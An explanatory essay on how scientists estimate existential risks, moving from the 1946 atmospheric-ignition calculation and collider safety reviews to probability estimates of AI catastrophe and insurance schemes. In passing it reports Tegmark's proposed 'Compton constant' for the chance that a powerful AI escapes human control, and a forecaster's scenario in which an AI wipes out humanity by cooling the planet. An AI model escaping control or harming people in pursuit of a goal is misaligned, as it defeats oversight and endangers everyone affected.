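A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller applied this test to the atmosphere in an August 1946 report. The first bomb had already exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945, but according to Bethe, the physicists had settled the question before the test.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which radiation from electrons would carry energy away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, in which nuclei fused whenever they touched and all the energy stayed where fusion released it. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and near 100 billion degrees the losses were only about twice the gains.

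No bomb could make enough air that hot. A small fireball would cool because the particles carrying its energy would escape, so the hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres. Heating it would require the complete fission of some 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, with all the energy going into the air, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

The three physicists still called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times that of the largest ever exploded.

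In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos were still badly wrong about fusion when they tried to predict the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. The atmospheric calculation was better protected against such mistakes because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger wherever they were in doubt, rather than aiming for accuracy, and still found a margin of safety.

### Three in a million

Many people know this story through a number that does not appear in the calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Compton had approved the test once the odds of disaster were calculated to be slightly below a certain limit. Among later accounts, Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, and the magazine Nautilus give the limit as three in a million, but Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine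 times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected loss would be roughly 7,000 lives at the higher limit and 800 at the lower.

Neither number can have come from comparing energy gains with losses. Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible". In Nautilus, Philip Ball questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton had a reputation to defend and apparently never corrected it. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was "far, far too large".

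People still invoke the number despite these objections. Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report in which Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. Tegmark and three students recommend calculating a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The bomb's designers did not need the odds because they had a physical argument that the reaction would die out, so their work is a weaker precedent than the name suggests.

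### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

The question arose again in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider that smashes gold nuclei together. Asked whether RHIC might make a black hole, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that this was not credible, but added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets. He considered a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his remark seems to have set off the controversy (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). Some opponents of colliders later went to court.

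A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up protons and neutrons. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert each nucleus it touched and grow until it had consumed the Earth. A microscopic black hole might also grow by absorbing the matter around it. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. This change, called vacuum decay, would be worse than the other two because it would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

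Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review these dangers. They published *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* in 1999 and revised it in 2000. They dismissed black holes because gravity between the colliding particles would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. A strangelet would be dangerous only if four conditions held, and they thought each unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, because nuclei repel a positive charge.

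### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also wanted evidence that relied less on theories of strange matter, so they looked to cosmic rays. These are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been striking the Earth, the Moon and one another for billions of years. Physicists argued that if such collisions could start a catastrophe, they would have started one already.

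For vacuum decay the numbers are very reassuring. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC's planned lifetime would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions destroyed us, Jaffe and colleagues put an upper limit on the risk of

(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

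Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and fast iron nuclei have hit iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times without turning it into strange matter. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris keeps moving fast, and a strangelet might break up before it slowed down. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

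Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and leave slow debris. Clouds that form new stars would sweep up any strangelets in the debris, which would then convert the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. The three physicists used this rate to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that ten years of RHIC would quickly destroy the Earth. They admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to defeat the argument. Jaffe and colleagues reported one such hypothesis, in which a strangelet lasts long enough to do damage on Earth but decays in space before it reaches a star.

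Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, its operator, CERN, commissioned a similar review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that at least 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with the LHC's collision energy or more had hit the Earth since it formed. About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in the LHC's two largest detectors combined, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on Earth alone. Across the visible universe, they had done so 10³¹ times.

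By then, data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelet production. Its collisions reached about 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which strangelets are very unlikely to form.

Black holes were harder for the reviewers to rule out. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory since 1999 had weakened Wilczek's theoretical reason for dismissing them. In some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make black holes. Stephen Hawking's theory predicts that these would evaporate at once, but nobody has directly observed the radiation they would emit. The Earth's survival was not enough to show that they would be harmless, because black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the planet if they had no electric charge. The reviewers therefore turned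 to white dwarfs and neutron stars, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even an uncharged black hole. A dangerous black hole would have quickly consumed any such star that stopped it, yet astronomers observe old ones. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

One safety argument had therefore lost much of its force within a decade, although the conclusion survived because physicists had found others.

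### Kent's critique

In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that their limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected to this interpretation, they withdrew the phrase and declined to judge what risk was acceptable. Kent found that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version.

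Even the much lower limit from Dar, De Rujula and Heinz is less comforting than it looks. With 6 billion people alive,

2/100,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The weakest of Brookhaven's revised limits, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000 expected deaths. (Kent's paper originally doubled this limit by mistake, which he corrected in 2015.) The true risk may be zero, but Kent points out that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability of catastrophe by the world's population.

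De Rujula and his co-authors had also written that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run had a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

To find an acceptable risk, Kent turned to British rules on radioactive waste. Regulators there wanted the yearly risk from certain rare events below one in a million, even though such an event would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, Kent scaled the limit to the population of the world:

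1/1,000,000 × 5/6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

Kent thought the acceptable risk should be well below this, at one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵). Counting future people makes the limit stricter still. If 10 billion people live at any one time, each for 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, then 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²². Kent conceded that counting future people is controversial.

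Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that far more die naturally. He takes the argument from the benefits of research more seriously, since physics might one day save many lives. But a laboratory that uses this argument has to show that the risk is worth taking, and Brookhaven had told the public that the risk was negligible.

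A risk limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is probably unworkable as a test for experiments, because the chance of a mistake in an argument for such a low risk is far higher than 10⁻¹⁵.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument for safety is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the probability of disaster has two parts:

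P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "given" as a vertical line,

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and disaster would have a 1 in 10,000 chance if it were. Then

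P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000.

The risk is about 100 times what the report claims, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that its argument is wrong. Lowering the report's figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. The chance of a flawed argument matters much less for ordinary risks, because a correction of this size makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%.

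The chance of failure may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where errors can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz's argument has around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give an overall chance of 0.3%.

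A scientific argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. With Castle Bravo, the error was in the model rather than the theory. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

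Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, the risk has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be under 0.15%. They knew of no argument for a figure that low and asked for further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

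*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Under this formula, such a number is almost no guide to the real risk, because it leaves out the chance that the physics behind it is wrong.

### Invented numbers

The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to measure. When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper on his blog in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), one reader parodied the calculation with an invented theory of the "pencilet", in which dropping a pencil hard enough would turn all matter in the universe into pencil. If physicists have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong to dismiss the theory, and it has a 1 in 10 chance of being true if they are, the risk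 is 1 in 100,000. The reader claimed this meant millions of expected deaths, but with 6 billion people the product is 60,000.

The parody depends on assuming a 1 in 10 chance of disaster if the safety proof is wrong. A mistake in a proof that pencils are safe would not be a reason to think they are dangerous. Another reader made the same point about a paper proving that he would not be impaled by a pink unicorn. If the assumed chance were 10⁻²⁰ instead, the expected deaths would fall to less than a trillionth of one. The formula is correct either way, but its result depends on a guess about that chance.

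Ord and colleagues had anticipated the objection about dropping a pencil. They argue that where nobody can describe a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. Strangelets and black holes are different because they fit theories that physicists have not ruled out. This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to judge first which mechanisms are plausible, and the formula doesn't show how to do that.

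Several independent arguments can reduce the danger of relying on any one of them. Sandberg (2008), in *It is hard not to write satire*, considers a claim made in court that the LHC's liquid helium coolant might explode in a fusion reaction. He counts about seven independent reasons why it would not. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are wrong is

(1/1,000)⁷ = 10⁻²¹.

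The 10⁻²¹ figure holds only if the seven are independent. If there were a 1 in a million chance that a single shared mistake undermined all seven, the chance of total failure would be about 1 in a million. Kent gives a similar warning about RHIC, where the evidence from cosmic rays relies partly on the theories it is supposed to support.

Sandberg admits that there are too many barely possible disasters to investigate, and that there is no rational way to tell which are safe to ignore when the stakes are global. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

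### What nature has not tried

The cosmic-ray argument has another weakness. People can exist only where no such disaster has happened, so they would find their planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom applied this point to the collider reviews in 2005, five years after RHIC started running.

They got round it by using the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets are older. If catastrophes were common, few late planets would last long enough to produce observers, and most observers would live on early ones. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that the Earth would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of forming so late if natural catastrophes sterilised planets more often than about once every 1.1 billion years. The Brookhaven review implied that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as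 often as a collider. The yearly risk from colliders is then at most

1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹².

With 6.5 billion people, a bound of 10⁻¹² a year allows fewer than 0.01 expected deaths a year. This is much lower than 120 expected deaths over ten years, but still a thousand times Kent's limit. The bound depends on a model of how planets form, and the chance that the argument is wrong is surely greater than 10⁻¹².

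Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only with certain human technologies, such as nuclear annihilation or extinction through engineered microorganisms. The Earth's survival is evidence only about things that happen without human help, so it cannot rule out a substance like ice-nine, just as billions of years of harmless uranium ore did not rule out the atomic bomb. Cosmic rays are evidence that a collider is safe because it repeats natural collisions, but they would not be evidence about a weapon, designed by AI or anyone else, that arranged matter in a way that had never occurred in nature.

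Physicists disagree about whether technology could ever trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum could decay at all, though six answered 50%, often to mean that they had no idea. Assuming it could decay, eleven gave a zero chance that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could trigger it. Some of them argued that the hot early universe, or the 13.7 billion years since, would already have triggered it. Five others answered 90% or more, on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow, perhaps with artificial black holes or an accelerator the size of the Sun.

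Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8% for this second question. Either that average or the count must be wrong, because five answers of at least 90% among twenty would make the average at least 22.5%, even if everyone else had said zero. Stone and colleagues stress that the survey has no bearing on the safety of existing or planned colliders. Some physicists who declined to take part had worried that journalists would report that it did.

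## Can an unprecedented AI catastrophe be given a probability?

Physicists who assessed colliders could calculate how often similar collisions had already happened in nature. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a catastrophe caused by AI, yet people often quote probabilities for one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized the use of these estimates in government. They argue that the existing estimates have no basis that a government could explain to the people its policies would restrict. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise.

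### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is induction, which estimates a new case from a set of past cases, called the reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

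Even plentiful data may not help much. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period. The number of attacks falls as the death toll rises, following a curve called a power law. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three powers of ten in deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent, which sets how fast the curve falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

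The second way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a trusted model. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can combine deduction with induction to estimate the risk from asteroids, because impacts follow known physics and small ones are common. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption tenuous, and the method does not address whether people would lose control of AI.

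Engineers can estimate the probability of a disaster in a complicated machine by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactors in a study published in 1975. This requires a list of the ways the machine can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most advanced AI should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is.

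That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". The forecaster still relies on past cases and theories, but doesn't have to show how they lead to the number. So the forecaster needs a track record to persuade people.

### How to score a forecaster

Two common scores measure a forecaster's track record. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score, where closer to zero is better, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry.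 Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither score would show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast separate sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that G never gives a probability below 1%.

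F and G do equally well on 99% of events. When the true probability p is below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Under the logarithmic score it is about 0.01² / 4 = 0.000025. Luck has a far larger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For luck to shrink to the size of G's disadvantage, N must be about

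0.1 / 0.000025² ≈ 160 million

forecasts under the logarithmic score and nearly a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give round figures of a hundred million and a trillion, and conclude that the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

That conclusion is too strong. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would separate them under either score. Checking only the low forecasts takes even fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 non-events would cast doubt on the forecasts. A better objection is that someone could pass this test on elections and wars but forecast AI badly, and we couldn't check because nobody has 300 resolved forecasts about anything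 like human extinction.

The logarithmic score also penalizes some mistakes far more than others. Anyone who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right does best by reporting the average, 0.505%, about half the higher figure. But the average is also the fair price for a bet on the event, so it is hard to call this a bias.

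### The tournament of 2022

The most elaborate attempt to forecast extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked through four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because a correct prediction of extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-term questions for predicting one another's answers.

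The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a population of eight billion, those probabilities correspond to 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. Even the lower estimate, if right, would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the organisers' graph. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

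The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the question together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Much of the disagreement came from general views about how the world works that had little to do with AI.

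The wording of the question can matter even more than who is asked. The institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, as titotal reports. That is 600,000 times lower, and it reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. The examples probably pulled answers down, but asking for a percentage may also push them up, because people seldom use percentages below 1.

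### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, for logarithmic scores of −2.5 and −3.8. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

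This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters. But it does not show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Accuracy on the short-term questions did not predict whether a person thought the long-term risks were high or low, so forecasters' records don't help anyone choose between sceptics and pessimists about extinction.

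The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which its paper *Introducing LEAP* describes. The institute had to revise its first report after critics found that it had misdescribed a question about what other people would predict. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the institute's survey of May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, where AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. For slow progress, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2100. For rapid progress, the median expert gave 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

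Separating the scenarios is an improvement, because two people who agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be can still give different overall estimates just because they disagree about when it will arrive. Events can settle the question of timing fairly soon, but they may never settle how dangerous such AI would be.

### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

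On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, and five risks stayed above 10%.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something without a price, such as democracy. These thresholds differ greatly in severity. A government could survive losing $100 billion to fraud, whereas the 2022 tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that, on that stricter definition, forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

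The different thresholds do not explain the whole gap. The institute's 2026 panel also considered an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one did happen, a 25% chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for a single category of risk, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

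The Delphi study's use of means may be part of the explanation, because a few high answers can pull a mean up. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. Recruitment may matter too, because some experts nominated themselves and each rated only the risks in their own field, where people tend to be most worried. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that their figures summarise what experts believe and should not be treated as measured frequencies.

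Nor can a reader add the risks up. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But the risks overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a single disaster could count several times.

Comparing the two scenarios is more useful to a government than either set of figures alone. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much difference a policy would make, whereas an overall chance of doom already includes a guess about what governments will do. The Delphi experts thought precautions would remove nearly half the risk from dangerous capabilities. But the study described the precautions only as "pragmatic and cost-effective", so each expert could have imagined a different policy.

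### What follows from refusing to give a number

Governments have to decide whether to spend money on a danger even when nobody can estimate it well. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If p is the chance without the programme, the expected saving is

1/2 × p × $10 trillion,

which exceeds $1 billion when p is above 1 in 5,000. A government that accepts the other figures and rejects the programme as poor value is acting as if p were lower than that, even if no official ever writes a number down. This argument yields only an upper limit, though, and a government that doubts the programme would work has another reason to reject it.

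Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. The first question is fair, because a claim that a policy raises the chance of extinction is a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event.

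Unreliable estimates can also be too low. Suppose someone estimates a risk at 1%, but the right figure is equally likely to be ten times lower or ten times higher. The average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so admitting the doubt has raised the estimate fivefold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the errors mostly run upwards, because people who think AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. But even if there is a 90% chance that the estimate is ten times too high, the average is

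(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.09%.

Almost all of that comes from the one-in-ten chance that the risk is really 10%, so that one-in-ten weight needs to be justified. Forecasters often think it is modest to give a high risk this much weight. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because a lower figure would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his figure is about 700 times too high.

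The best argument for stating probabilities is that they show where people disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Each then considers an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance by 2030 and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 0.5% if it happened. The colleague gives it an 80% chance and would go up to 11%. To be consistent, today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If the grid survives, the colleague therefore has to come down to 6%, because

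(0.8 × 11%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 10%.

The colleague has now committed to a claim that others can check in 2030, unlike "AI is very dangerous."

Probabilities also let people follow a changing situation. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question was settled within months, and there were many past invasions to compare it with. Neither is true of AI extinction, so a rising estimate might reflect new evidence or just a change of mood.

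### Outcomes nobody has listed

Every forecast so far starts from a question that somebody thought to ask. Probabilities must add up to 100% across all possible outcomes, so nobody can assign them properly if some outcomes are missing from the list.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. They use a standard model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is

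X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of disasters and each Z is the cost of one. Both N and the Zs are uncertain. If disasters happen on average once in 50 years and cost $100 billion each, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. Now suppose that someone thinks of a different disaster, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $5 trillion. It adds $5 billion a year, so an analyst who relied only on past disasters would have missed more than two-thirds of the expected loss.

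Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters assess them separately. An agency would combine and publish the results, then commission the next scenario. They want the scenarios to be detailed enough to show what people could have done to prevent the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist attacks the New York subway using an AI that designs molecules.

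Detailed scenarios create a problem for the underwriters, because a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. The chance of an attack on one particular subway line on one particular winter morning is practically zero, so to be useful, the scenario has to stand for a family of similar attacks. Someone then has to decide how large that family is, which is again a choice of reference class. The method can add outcomes to the list, but it cannot show how many are still missing.

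### A precedent in terrorism insurance

American insurers already do part of this work. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the source of the Atlanta car-bomb exercise, in 2002 after the 11 September attacks. The programme has collected data from insurers since 2016, and all but the smallest have had to take part since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud-computing provider for up to a week. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar programme for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Terrorism insurance is now a thriving market, though many people in late 2001 thought that nobody could insure against terrorism.

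They concede that an AI disaster might be global, or set off further disasters, in ways that a single attack would not, but they argue that much of the damage would still be of a familiar kind. An insurer who can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing can do so whether terrorists or an AI caused the failure. They also expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears, because people who estimate losses for a living will discount implausible scenarios.

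The precedent has a large gap, however, because in the yearly exercise insurers estimate what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. The growth of the market does not fill this gap. The federal government pays most of the losses above a certain level, so insurers can sell cover without judging how likely the very worst attacks are, and that is the kind of event that matters most in the debate about AI.

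For AI, insurers also lack basic data on how often losses occur and how large they are, so *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a national database of AI incidents. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident and that insurers might lack the capacity to cover one, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

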